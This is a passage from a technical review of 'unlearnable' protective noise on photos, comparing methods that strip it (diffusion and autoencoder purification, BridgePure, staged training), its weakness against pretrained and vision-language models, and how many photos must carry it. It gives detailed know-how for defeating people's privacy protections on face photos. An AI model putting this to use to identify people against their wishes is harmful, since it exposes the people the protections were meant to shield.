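During the search, the method applies every operation and mixes the results with adjustable weights, so it can use gradients instead of trying combinations at random. On error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 trained this way was 80.0% accurate, compared with 77.3% for a random search over the same operations. The advantage disappeared on two other network designs. UEraser's three hand-picked changes beat both searches at 83.9%, but applying them in a poor order reduced accuracy to 69.2%.

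The learned combinations also transferred badly. When Dang, Sura and Xiong applied combinations learned on error-minimising noise to photos with autoregressive noise, accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 48.0% for random search and 89.4% for UEraser. A trainer who doesn't know which noise the photos carry would do better with the simpler method.

### Progressive staged training

Staged training builds on the finding that networks learn some real content before they come to rely on the noise, and that the early layers play a large part in this. Dang and colleagues needed a warning sign that doesn't require clean photos. They use the vectors that the network's second-to-last layer produces for 1,000 protected photos, reduced to two dimensions. For each pair of categories i and j, they compute

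d_ij / (r_i · a_i + r_j · a_j)

where d_ij is the smallest distance between a vector in one category and a vector in the other, a_i is the average distance from category i's vectors to their centre, and r_i is the largest such distance. The average over all pairs is high when the categories form tight, well-separated clusters. Noise that gives away the label produces such clusters suddenly, whereas real content produces them slowly.

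If the score exceeds a threshold at the end of an epoch, the trainer discards that epoch, returns to the last saved network and multiplies the learning rate of each layer i by

α_i = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(i / (βτ) − l))

Here l is the number of layers, τ is the number of alarms so far and β sets how quickly the slowdown spreads. In a network with 20 layers and β = 1/5, the first alarm almost stops learning in layers 1 to 3, halves the learning rate of layer 4 and barely affects the rest. After the second alarm, layer 8 is the one whose learning rate is halved. The early layers thus keep what they learned before the noise began to dominate training.

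The full method also changes the colours of the photos at random, converts some of them to greyscale and fine-tunes the finished network. A ResNet-18 then reached an accuracy of 87.1% with error-minimising noise, 78.9% with robust noise and 85.1% with error-maximising noise. Unlike adversarial training, the full method did not reduce accuracy on clean photos, which was 93.8%. It took about five times as long as ordinary training.

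The staged learning rates account for only part of this. On error-minimising noise, they gave 58.6% by themselves, and adding the colour changes raised this to 80.2%. Since greyscale conversion can undo that noise on its own, the colour changes may account for most of the combined result. On robust noise, the staged learning rates did better alone, with 82.1%. The results also depend on the network. A DenseNet-121 reached only 46.6% on error-maximising noise with the full method, and a ResNet-18 reached 40.5% on error-minimising noise on ImageNet.

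### Cleaning photos with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that generates pictures by removing noise. Its developers add random noise to real pictures in many small steps and train the network to reverse them. A trainer can use such a model to purify a protected photo. The first half of the process mixes the photo with random noise:

x_t = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · z

where x is the clean photo, δ the protective noise, z random noise and a a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the steps go on. In the second half, the diffusion model removes noise until an ordinary-looking picture remains.

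Adding random noise doesn't by itself erase the protection. Suppose the protective noise changes each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels, and the random noise has a typical size of 40. Nobody could tell the two apart at a single pixel, but a detector that knows the protective pattern and adds up its traces over the whole picture would get a total about 11 times larger than random noise typically produces. The protection is removed mainly in the second half of the cleaning, because the model then redraws the picture from what it has learned about unprotected photos, which don't contain the pattern.

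Adding too little random noise leaves some protection in place, while adding too much destroys real detail. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by running several short rounds instead of one long one. In each step, they also pull the picture towards the protected photo, using pixel differences and LPIPS, the measure of visible difference that LowKey uses. The protected photo is a good guide to the clean one because the protective noise has to be nearly invisible.

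In one experiment, a diffusion model trained on 10,000 unprotected CIFAR-10 pictures without labels cleaned the protected photos, and a ResNet-18 was then trained on the cleaned photos in the usual way. Its accuracy was 93.1% for error-minimising noise, 92.2% for robust noise, 92.4% for synthetic squares and 90.8% for error-maximising noise, compared with 95.3% for photos that had never been protected. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was between 65% and 71% for the cleaned photos, compared with 78.8% for unprotected ones.

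The 10,000 pictures came from CIFAR-10's test set, so the diffusion model had already seen the pictures used to test the classifier. This probably made little difference, because the classifier still reached 92.1% on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise when Jiang and colleagues trained the diffusion model on CIFAR-100 instead. Even a diffusion model trained only on photos of house numbers raised accuracy to 89.3%, though the cleaned pictures were blurry. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the house-number model reached only 52.9%.

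A trainer therefore doesn't need unprotected photos of the same user, or even of the same things. Protecting more photos is unlikely to leave trainers with nothing to learn from, because nobody can protect every picture on the internet.

The main tests of AVATAR, an earlier diffusion method, are a less realistic measure of the threat. The diffusion model in those tests learned from the clean originals of the same photos that carried the noise, and a trainer who had those originals could simply train the classifier on them.

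### Cleaning photos with an autoencoder

Yu, Wang and colleagues clean photos without any unprotected ones. They use a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses a picture into a short description and a decoder that redraws the picture from it. The network minimises

‖x′ − x̂‖² + λ · max(K, K₀)

where x′ is the protected photo and x̂ the redrawn one. K measures how far the descriptions depart from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information they can carry. There is no reward for lowering K below the target K₀, so K₀ sets how strongly the network compresses the photos.

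Their analysis suggests that this limit especially suppresses effective noise. For a feature that differs between two categories, let r be half the distance between the categories' averages, divided by the spread within each category. A good shortcut has a high r because it is nearly the same in all photos of one category and different in the other. They prove that keeping such a feature adds between ½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²) to K, so a feature adds more the more reliably it reveals the label. The addition is at most 0.35 at r = 1 and at least 1.6 at r = 10.

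The proof assumes that features are independent and normally distributed, which is a large simplification for photos. The experiments still support the idea. In tests with three kinds of noise, the autoencoder and JPEG compression changed the pictures by about the same amount, but classifiers trained on the autoencoder's versions were more accurate.

The full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that predicts the noise:

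1. Train the autoencoder with a strict limit, so that the redrawn photos lose most of the noise along with some detail. The difference between each photo and its redrawn version then contains most of the noise.
2. Train the second decoder to predict this difference from the compressed description and the photo's label. Subtract its prediction from the photo.
3. Train a new autoencoder on the results with a looser limit, and subtract the predicted noise again.
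4. Redraw the photos once more and use these versions for training.

On CIFAR-10, this gave an accuracy of 91.4% for error-minimising noise, 90.5% for error-maximising noise, 86.4% for robust noise and 89.0% for the one-pixel shortcut that had defeated adversarial training. The average over eight kinds of noise was 90%, compared with 56% for JPEG compression that changed the pictures by about the same amount. Without the last step, the average was only 40.1%. On 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy rose from 1–13% to 73–77%, compared with 80.5% for clean photos. Cleaning CIFAR-10 and training the classifier took 41 minutes in total, less than a fifth of the time for adversarial training.

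The trainer does not need to know which photos are protected. When a fifth of the photos in CIFAR-10 had error-minimising noise, a detector based on D-VAE found all the protected photos, though 29% of the photos it flagged were unprotected. After the flagged photos were cleaned, a classifier reached 93.5% accuracy.

The same network can also add protective noise to other photos. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained D-VAE on 500 photos with error-minimising noise, 1% of CIFAR-10, and used it to make noise for the other 99%. A classifier trained on the resulting photos was 10.1% accurate. Anyone with a small set of protected photos could therefore copy a protection method without the original tool.

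### Learning from before-and-after pairs

Trainers can use a public protective tool too. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) call the resulting risk "protection leakage". A trainer collects a few unprotected photos, such as ones a user posted before the tool existed or a friend took at a party, and runs them through the tool. A network can learn from the resulting pairs of original and protected photos to reverse the protection. The trainer doesn't need to know how the tool works.

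Wang, Lu and colleagues use a diffusion bridge, a model that learns to turn each protected photo back into its original in gradual steps. Ordinary diffusion cleaning first adds heavy random noise to the photo. The bridge starts from the protected photo itself and uses it again at every step, so it keeps more fine detail. On CIFAR-10, the bridge brought protected photos closer to their originals, while the other cleaning methods they tested moved the photos further away.

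A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photos cleaned with 500 pairs reached 93.6% accuracy for error-minimising noise and 93.8% for the synthetic squares, compared with 94.0% for clean photos. Robust noise and error-maximising noise were harder to remove, and accuracy reached only 84.3% and 86.8%, but 4,000 pairs raised both to about 93%. For the synthetic squares, 100 pairs were enough to reach 93%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, 100 pairs gave only 50% and 200 gave 69%.

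Pairs help the trainer far more than the unprotected photos alone. Adding 500 unprotected photos to protected CIFAR-10 gave an average accuracy of 49.3% across nine kinds of noise, while using 500 to make pairs gave 91.9%.

The method also works on faces, at least for classifiers. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell apart the 100 people with the most photos in WebFace. It identified 87.8% of test photos after training on clean photos, but only 1.7% to 3.2% after training on photos with one of three kinds of noise. Cleaning with 500 pairs restored accuracy to 87.8% for error-minimising noise and the synthetic squares, and to 82.5% for error-maximising noise. They did not test Fawkes or LowKey, so the result doesn't show how well a bridge would move cloaked gallery photos back towards the user's real face.

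A trainer may not need pairs for everyone. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested the synthetic squares on CIFAR-100 and made pairs for only ten categories. Five pairs per category raised accuracy on those ten above the level for unprotected photos. If the same holds for faces, someone who wants to recognise a few particular people could do so with a few old photos of each.

The trainer needs pairs made with the same tool that protected the photos, since a bridge trained on one kind of noise was much less effective against others. The photos in the pairs should also be similar to those the trainer wants to clean. With 4,000 pairs from CIFAR-100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3% for the synthetic squares, 63.9% for error-minimising noise and 30.2% for robust noise. Ordinary diffusion cleaning is less affected by such differences.

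Some of the main experiments also made the leak larger than it would be in practice. The researchers computed error-minimising noise for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos together, then set some aside as pairs. A real trainer would run new photos through the tool separately, which could produce a different pattern. In a further test, the researchers computed one error-minimising pattern per category on 40,000 photos and applied it to new ones, and 500 pairs gave 94.0%. With error-maximising noise made separately for the new photos, 500 pairs gave 80.2% and 4,000 gave 93.1%. They did not run this check for error-minimising noise that differs from photo to photo.

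An attacker who can download a protection tool can use it to make pairs of original and protected images. Glaze, which artists use against image generators that imitate their style, runs on the user's own computer. Five or ten pairs of paintings were enough to train a bridge model that removed Glaze's visible effects on the generated pictures.

Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that tools use secret random settings, avoid offline versions and check that users own the photos they submit. The last two measures would be awkward for face photos because users would have to send unprotected pictures and proof of identity to a central service, creating another collection of named faces for someone to steal or misuse. Mixing several kinds of noise doesn't help. When each photo received one of five kinds at random, an ordinary classifier reached 61.6% accuracy, and 500 pairs raised this to 93.1%.

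### The methods compared

The table gives the accuracy on clean test photos of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photos with a noise budget of 8/255. The rows for UEraser and staged training come from Dang and colleagues, whose network reached 92.4% on clean photos. The other accuracies come from Wang, Lu and colleagues, whose network reached 94.0%. The costs are the developers' own measurements.

| Method | What the trainer needs besides the protected photos | Computing cost | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Error-maximising |
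|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | – | 23.8% | 21.0% | 9.5% |
| UEraser | Nothing | 2 times ordinary training | 86.1% | 67.5% | 51.1% |
| Staged training, full method | Nothing | 5 times ordinary training | 87.1% | 78.9% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | Nothing | 14 times ordinary training | 83.9% | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| D-VAE | Nothing | 2.6 times ordinary training, cleaning included | 88.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% |
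| AVATAR | The clean originals | A diffusion model trained on 50,000 photos | 88.5% | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues' diffusion method | 10,000 unprotected photos | About 30% of the time for adversarial training | 90.7% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| BridgePure, 500 pairs | The tool and 500 unprotected photos | 22.5 hours on one data-centre processor | 93.6% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| BridgePure, 4,000 pairs | The tool and 4,000 unprotected photos | 22.5 hours on one data-centre processor | 93.9% | 93.5% | 92.9% |

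A trainer who has only the protected photos can get above 80% accuracy on all three kinds of noise. With unprotected photos or access to the tool as well, the trainer gets close to the accuracy reached with clean photos.

The comparison somewhat favours BridgePure because Wang, Lu and colleagues report its best result from four settings for each kind of noise. Their figures for D-VAE are also lower than its developers' own, by seven points for error-maximising noise. Even so, D-VAE restores most of the accuracy by either group's measurements.

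Computing costs could still deter a trainer with a very large collection. BridgePure took 138 seconds to clean 64 ImageNet photos on one processor, about two seconds each. At that speed, cleaning a billion photos would take one processor 68 years, or a thousand processors about 25 days. A trainer who first detected the protected photos and cleaned only those would need far less time, particularly while few people protect their photos.

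### Newer noise and informed trainers

Few designers of recent noise have reported tests against a trainer who knows their method. Zhang and colleagues list purification and adapted training among the countermeasures such a trainer would use. DUNE's developers came closest to testing this when they tried removing their own colour shift before compression. FUSE was tested only against filters and compression, which a trainer might apply without knowing about the noise, and DivTrackee was tested against a tracker that never retrained its extractor.

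Two teams working on countermeasures also considered how users of the noise might adapt. Dang and colleagues computed noise to account for staged training and report that it protected photos only weakly. Dang, Sura and Xiong argue that if a user made noise immune to one picture operation, their search would shift to other operations, but they have not tested this. Wang, Lu and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that they knew of no protective noise that could effectively resist cleaning with diffusion models.

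## Whether the noise works on models that are already trained

In nearly all the tests of unlearnable examples described so far, the classifier started from random weights. Most trainers instead download a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, replace its last layer with one for their own categories and continue training on the scraped photos. This procedure, called fine-tuning, needs far fewer labelled photos than training from scratch.

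Unlearnable examples work only if the network comes to rely on the noise before it has learned much from the content. A network with random weights recognises neither, and the noise is easier to learn. A pretrained network already responds to fur, wheels and sky, so its new last layer only has to learn which of these go with "cat". If the content soon brings the loss close to zero, the network will learn little from the noise, by Huang and colleagues' own argument that a network learns little when its loss is low.

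### Existing noise on a pretrained classifier

In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six existing kinds of noise on networks pretrained on ImageNet. They added noise to every CIFAR-10 training photo and fine-tuned all the weights at a low learning rate. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures for three of the six.

| Pretrained network | No noise | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Synthetic squares |
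|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.1% | 61.8% | 74.5% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 57.5% | 85.1% | 65.0% |
| VGG-11 | 88.4% | 80.9% | 63.3% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.2% | 63.3% | 61.1% | 62.7% |

A ResNet-18 trained from random weights reached accuracies of 16.4%, 15.2% and 13.5% with the same three kinds of noise. Pretraining therefore removed most of the protection, though the noise still lowered this network's accuracy by between 10 and 30 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, two of the three kinds of noise barely lowered accuracy. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 55.7% on clean photos, 55.5% with error-minimising noise and 55.2% with robust noise.

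Error-minimising noise worked better on photographed house numbers, where it cut accuracy from 91.0% to 37.6%. ImageNet consists of photos of animals and objects, so training on it probably helps less with digits. Robust noise left accuracy at 76.5%, which fits this explanation less well.

These tests may understate what a skilled trainer could achieve. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 photos usually reaches about 95% accuracy, so the pretrained one, at 84.1%, learned less from the photos than it could have. Pretraining is most useful to a trainer who has few labelled photos, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per category.

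### Which layers resist the noise

To check that the pretrained weights were responsible, Li and colleagues replaced more and more of a ResNet-18's four main blocks of layers with randomly initialised ones, until no pretrained weights were left. They trained each version on protected photos. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more pretrained layers.

They also added up how far the weights moved during training. In a network trained from scratch, error-minimising noise kept the movement small, as Huang and colleagues had intended. The pretrained network's weights moved about as far on protected photos as on clean ones. Its accuracy on the training photos and on clean test pictures rose together, so it was evidently learning from what the photos showed.

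Whether the noise works depends most on whether the early layers are trained. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, loaded pretrained weights into a ResNet-18, froze some of its blocks and trained the rest on protected CIFAR-10 photos. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 79.3% when they froze the first two blocks and 12.4% when they froze the last two. With error-minimising noise, the figures were 64.9% and 43.2%. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' finding that early layers pick up the noise and pass it on. A trainer can freeze these layers with a line or two of code, which also saves computing time.

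Wang, Ni and colleagues then compared a network's internal features for a clean photo and its protected copy. In a network with frozen early layers, the similarity in the first two stages was above 0.98, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. In a network trained from scratch, the similarity fell layer by layer. They conclude that pretrained early layers filter out the noise because those layers respond mainly to the coarse patterns that dominate natural pictures, whereas the noise is relatively strong at medium and fine scales.

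"Relatively" here means that they divide the noise's energy at each scale by the photo's own. Photos contain so much coarse structure that almost any faint noise will look fine-grained by this measure. The result therefore does not contradict Liu and colleagues' compression tests, which found that error-minimising noise is coarser than other kinds.

Another experiment supports the filtering account more directly. During pretraining, Wang, Ni and colleagues attached extra classifiers to the early layers, which forced those layers to learn features that already distinguish the categories. As they gave these classifiers more weight, the accuracy of a network later trained on error-minimising noise rose from 66.5% to 80.6%.

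### BAIT

An obvious response is to compute the noise on a pretrained surrogate, which Li and colleagues tried with the older methods, with mixed results. On CIFAR-10, using the pretrained surrogate lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures from 74.5% to 56.1% with robust noise, but only from 61.8% to 59.8% with error-minimising noise.

Their own method, BAIT, changes what the noise has to achieve. Let x_i be a photo from category i and δ_i the noise pattern for that category. BAIT solves

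min over δ of the average of L(f(x_i + δ_j; θ), j), where θ minimises the average of L(f(x_i + δ_i; θ), i)

for categories j different from i. The second part is the inner problem, in which the surrogate's weights θ adapt to photos with their true labels, as a trainer's network would. The outer problem is to find patterns that make this surrogate give wrong answers. The algorithm approximates the solution by repeating three steps:

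1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy for one step on photos that carry their own category's pattern, with their true labels.
2. Hold the copy fixed. Add another category's pattern to each photo and adjust that pattern so that the copy predicts the other category.
3. Go back to the surrogate and train it for one step on photos with their own category's updated pattern and their true labels.

For example, the second step may add the cat pattern to a photo of a dog and adjust the pattern until the network labels the photo "cat", which matches the pattern but not the photo. Users later post cat photos that carry this pattern, and the trainer correctly labels them "cat".

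Error-minimising noise is always computed on a photo whose content indicates the same label as the noise, so the loss can be low even if the network makes little use of the noise. BAIT's patterns have to outweigh content that the network recognises and that indicates a different label.

BAIT moves from easy wrong labels to hard ones. For each photo, it starts with the wrong category to which the surrogate gives the highest probability, which for a dog might be "cat". It then picks wrong categories at random, and finally uses the one with the lowest probability, such as "ship". Each stage lasts 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 23.7% with only the easy stage, 20.6% after adding the random one and 14.4% with all three. The versions with more stages presumably also trained for longer, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

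The full method cut the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.1% to 14.4%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The other three networks in the table reached between 14.8% and 22.1%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 still reached 20.8%, about twenty times the accuracy expected from guessing.

### What BAIT assumes about the trainer

For these results, Li and colleagues computed the noise on the same pretrained network that the trainer later fine-tuned. A user will rarely know which network that is, so the transfer tests are a better guide to protection in practice.

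BAIT did fairly well against pretrained models. Noise computed on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 left 20.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the trainer's network had instead been pretrained on CIFAR-100. It also beat the older methods on seven other network designs, including three vision transformers, which generally resisted noise better than the older designs. Patterns made on CIFAR-10 also worked on other image collections, leaving 24.9% accuracy on photos of 102 kinds of flower and 24.2% on 100 ImageNet categories, where the other methods left between 38% and 59%. These are large reductions, but a classifier that picks the right one of 100 categories about a quarter of the time has still learned a good deal.

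The surrogate does not have to be pretrained. With a randomly initialised surrogate, BAIT reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 22.8%, only two points higher than with a pretrained one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the wrong labels, which would help a user who cannot guess the trainer's weights.

BAIT also withstands moderate compression. Accuracy was 17.1% after JPEG compression at quality 50, but rose to 68.1% at quality 10, compared with 74.0% for clean photos compressed the same way. Li and colleagues regard quality 10 as extreme because it visibly damages the pictures, but a trainer who cares only about accuracy can accept that damage.

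BAIT adds the same noise pattern to every photo in a category. This may be a more serious weakness, because orthogonal projection worked well against shared noise when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues report no test of projection, adversarial training or purification with a diffusion model, and they do not test faces.

### Noise that passes through frozen layers

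Wang, Ni and colleagues also designed noise for pretrained networks, but concentrated on trainers who freeze the early layers. They first computed error-minimising noise on one set of ImageNet weights. It held accuracy to 28% on a network with those weights, but accuracy was 45% or more on the same design with other weights, including two later versions also trained on ImageNet. Such noise depends on details of individual weights that another training run does not reproduce.

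Shallow semantic camouflage is a remedy meant to produce noise that early layers process as part of the picture. A surrogate network trains on protected photos, with a penalty if its early features differ from those a frozen reference network produces for the clean photos. The penalty compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together across the picture. They capture texture but not where things are. The algorithm then adjusts the noise to lower the surrogate's loss, resets the surrogate and repeats the process. The penalty acts on the surrogate's weights, so it shapes the noise only indirectly, because the noise has to work on a network whose early layers behave much like pretrained ones.

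The table compares this method with BAIT and two older methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both of BAIT's figures and the figures for fine-tuning all layers come from Li and colleagues, and the rest come from Wang, Ni and colleagues. The last column is for networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 with the extra early classifiers, and the two columns before it are for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Noise | Trained from scratch | All layers fine-tuned | Early layers frozen | Early layers frozen, extra classifiers in pretraining |
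|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.5% | 61.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.3% | 74.5% | 50.4% | 56.2% |
| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Semantic camouflage | 12.3% | – | 33.0% | 47.2% |

Semantic camouflage clearly improves on the older methods when early layers are frozen, but it does not bring accuracy near chance. With other network designs pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 28.0% to 42.2%. The table does not show whether semantic camouflage is better than BAIT, because the two teams used different training procedures and neither tested the other's noise. Li and colleagues froze single blocks and report that BAIT remained relatively effective, but they give the results only as a graph.

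The exact figures for frozen layers are also somewhat uncertain. Wang, Ni and colleagues report 55.5% for error-minimising noise in one set of tests with the first block frozen, but 65.2% in another that appears to use nearly the same set-up. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

### Private photo sets and vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in ordinary sentences. It combines an image encoder, its feature extractor, with a language model, both already trained on enormous datasets. In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) consider someone who collects a person's photos, writes captions giving the person's name and relationships, and fine-tunes such a model on them. Anyone can then show the model another photo of that person and ask who it is.

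The photos used to test this threat show people alone, or with their possessions, classmates, colleagues, partners, relatives or friends. Each of these seven groups covers ten people, with about 25 photos per person. The trainer also uses synthetic pictures of the same people. Fine-tuning uses LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

Their protective tool, DP²-VL, works more like a cloak than like error-minimising noise. Let z be the features that the model's image encoder and connecting layer produce for the clean photo, and z′ the features for the protected one. The tool minimises

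exp(10 · cos(z′, z)) − log((1 + cos(z′, −z)) / 2)

where cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The first term is about 22,000 at the start and 1 once the vectors are at right angles, so it drives them apart. After that it has little effect, and the second term keeps pulling the protected photo towards the opposite of its original features. The noise budget is 8/255, and the optimisation takes 1,000 steps. At each step the tool also blurs, resizes, crops or otherwise alters the photo at random, so that the noise does not depend on exact pixels.

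The tests with single-person photos used LLaVA-1.5. Without protection, the fine-tuned model revealed the person's identity in 94.0% of cases when asked for a general description and in 95.2% when asked targeted questions. The table lists these rates for protected photos after various kinds of processing. DiffPure cleans photos with a diffusion model.

| Processing of the protected photos | General questions | Targeted questions |
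|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Resizing | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 24.4% | 27.6% |
| DiffPure, 250 steps | 22.3% | 26.8% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| Strong blur | 32.4% | 38.6% |

The protection survives all of these treatments better than most unlearnable examples survive purification. But ordinary JPEG compression raises the identification rate from 2.1% to between 16% and 24%, and a stranger with several photos of the same person can query the model more than once. Longer purification worked less well than shorter, perhaps because it also removed details of the face. The result for strong blur is hard to interpret because the model tended to repeat memorised answers regardless of the picture, so some of its correct answers may have been luck.

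Miao and colleagues acknowledge that purification weakens their noise and that the noise works best when nearly all the photos carry it. With 80% of the photos protected, the model still identified the person in 50.7% of cases when asked general questions.

DP²-VL also worked on the models Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, with identification rates of 3.1% and 5.2% for general questions, but Miao and colleagues computed new noise for each one. The most important limit is that these results do not show that a photo protected against one model is protected against the others, which is what a user needs.

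Other work suggests such transfer is difficult. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, tested noise on five models other than their surrogates, using questions about pictures. Noise on the pictures alone had small and inconsistent effects. It lowered one model's accuracy on medical pictures from 58.9% to 52.3%, but raised another's on everyday scenes from 56.6% to 61.4%. Their full method also adds short trigger phrases to the text and steers the model's attention towards the triggers and the noise. It lowered accuracy more consistently, mostly by 2 to 8 percentage points.

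Adding noise to photos of famous people may not help at all. Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 100 photos of Donald Trump. The model identified Trump in 97% of test photos after training on clean pictures, 95% with error-minimising noise and 98.5% with error-maximising noise. In a test with other celebrities, noise raised the rate, for instance from 92.2% to 100% for Angelina Jolie. Only changes to the captions worked reliably. When the captions named Joe Biden instead of Trump, identification of Trump fell to 0%.

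Yi and colleagues did not test DP²-VL, so their results do not contradict it. The older noise was designed for classifiers, whereas DP²-VL attacks the encoder that the trainer will use. Trump, unlike an ordinary user, also probably appeared in many of the pictures used to train LLaVA's encoder. The caption method does little against the trainer Miao and colleagues describe, who writes the captions and knows the right name.

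### When the trainer only compares photos

A trainer may not need to fine-tune an existing model. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of simple classifiers on top of two frozen image encoders, CLIP and DINOv3. The classifiers averaged 74.8% accuracy across 11 datasets with one labelled picture per category and 87.2% with 16. They took seconds to train, while fine-tuning CLIP's own encoders took up to two hours per dataset and reached 83.1% with 16 pictures per category.

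A face gallery needs no training, so noise designed to spoil training could help only by accident, if it moved a photo's vector far enough. The similarity of over 0.98 that Wang, Ni and colleagues measured in early layers suggests that older kinds of noise hardly do this, although they tested a general image classifier, not a face recogniser. Huang and colleagues' own network could still match the faces of people it had failed to learn by name, which suggests the same.

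A user can still try to move the photo's vector, as a cloak does. But the user doesn't know which extractor will be used, and LowKey's cloaks gave little protection against one built from CLIP. DP²-VL also moves the vector, so it might disturb a comparison between a clean photo and a protected one. But it moves each photo towards the opposite of its own features, so photos that were similar before would probably end up close together again. Someone who searched with one of Alice's protected photos could then find the others, as with Fawkes.

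Developers have begun to design noise against vision-language models that never train on the photo. *PrivMark* (2026) aims to stop such a model from describing a person's biometric traits while leaving its answers to other questions largely unchanged. The user has to compute this noise on models whose weights are available and hope that it also works on whichever model someone later uses to analyse the photo.

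Unlearnable examples are still useful when existing extractors represent the content poorly and a trainer has to learn from the photos themselves. That may be true of unusual medical images or a company's product defects, but it is rarely true of faces, because developers have already trained extractors to tell strangers apart using millions of other people's photos.

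## How many of a person's photos must be protected

How many photos must carry noise depends on what the user wants. Spoiling the trainer's model for everybody takes noise on nearly every photo in the training set, whoever posted it. A user who only wants to keep their own photos from improving the model can protect them one at a time. A user who wants to avoid being recognised needs noise on nearly all the photos of themselves, including those that other people took.

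### Spoiling the whole model

Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise to a random share of the CIFAR-10 training photos and trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture. For comparison, they trained the same network on the clean photos alone. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures when each protected photo had its own noise.

| Share of photos protected | Clean and protected photos | Clean photos alone |
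|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | – |
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

Nearly all the loss in a model's accuracy comes from protecting the last fifth of the photos, and leaving even a tenth unprotected lets the model keep most of its accuracy. Cai and colleagues tested FUSE, their noise spread over all frequencies. The network reached 9.4% accuracy when every photo carried the noise and 82.9% when 90% of them did.

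The network can't use the noise to fit the clean photos, so it has to learn what they show, and what it learns also works on clean test pictures. It may still learn the noise as well. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding the shared pattern of a wrong category to clean test pictures and checking whether the network named that category. With error-minimising patterns, it did so about three times in four, but only if at least 80% of the training photos had carried them. At 80%, the network also labelled 87% of clean pictures correctly, so it had evidently learned to use both the noise and the content.

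No individual can spoil a model trained on a large scrape by adding adversarial noise to their own photos. Someone who controls nearly the whole collection, such as a platform or dataset owner, might be able to, but only if the trainer can't find a modest number of clean photos elsewhere.

### Keeping one's own photos from helping

The same experiment is more encouraging for a user who only wants to avoid helping to train a model. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected, adding the 40,000 protected photos to the 10,000 clean ones raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Without noise, they would have raised it by 10.7 points, so the noise removed about three-quarters of that gain. Huang and colleagues also trained a network on the protected photos alone, and it failed. They conclude that good results on mixtures don't necessarily mean the noise failed, because most of the accuracy comes from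 the clean photos.

How much protected photos help a trainer depends on the noise and on how the trainer uses the photos. The next table covers CIFAR-10 with 80% of the photos protected. Its last column gives the gain from adding the protected photos as a share of the gain from adding the same photos without noise. The first row uses results from Huang and colleagues, the next three from Cai and colleagues, and the last two from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

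| Training and noise | Clean fifth alone | With protected photos | All photos clean | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, error-minimising | 84.3% | 86.9% | 95.0% | 24% |
| From scratch, FUSE | 84.3% | 84.7% | 94.7% | 3% |
| Fine detail filtered out, error-minimising | 77.3% | 83.9% | 90.4% | 51% |
| Fine detail filtered out, FUSE | 77.3% | 79.4% | 90.4% | 16% |
| Pretrained, error-minimising | 73.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 65% |
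| Pretrained, BAIT | 73.9% | 75.0% | 84.1% | 10% |

On a pretrained network, photos with error-minimising noise keep about two-thirds of their training value. Li and colleagues designed a newer noise, BAIT, for such networks, and it removes most of that value. Li and colleagues describe the gains from protected photos as small, which is fair for BAIT but not for error-minimising noise. When 90% of the photos were protected, including them raised accuracy from 67.6% to 77.3% with error-minimising noise and to 71.9% with BAIT.

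Differences of a point or less probably mean little. With 70% of the photos protected by FUSE, for example, the mixture scored 85.4%, one point below the clean photos alone. The unfiltered results that Cai and colleagues give for error-minimising noise don't independently confirm the original experiment, because at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% protection they are identical to the figures that Huang and colleagues published for shared noise.

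A user who doesn't want their photos to help train a model can therefore largely prevent it for each photo they protect, whatever others do. The trainer will hardly notice, since one person's photos are a tiny part of a large collection.

### Protecting one whole category

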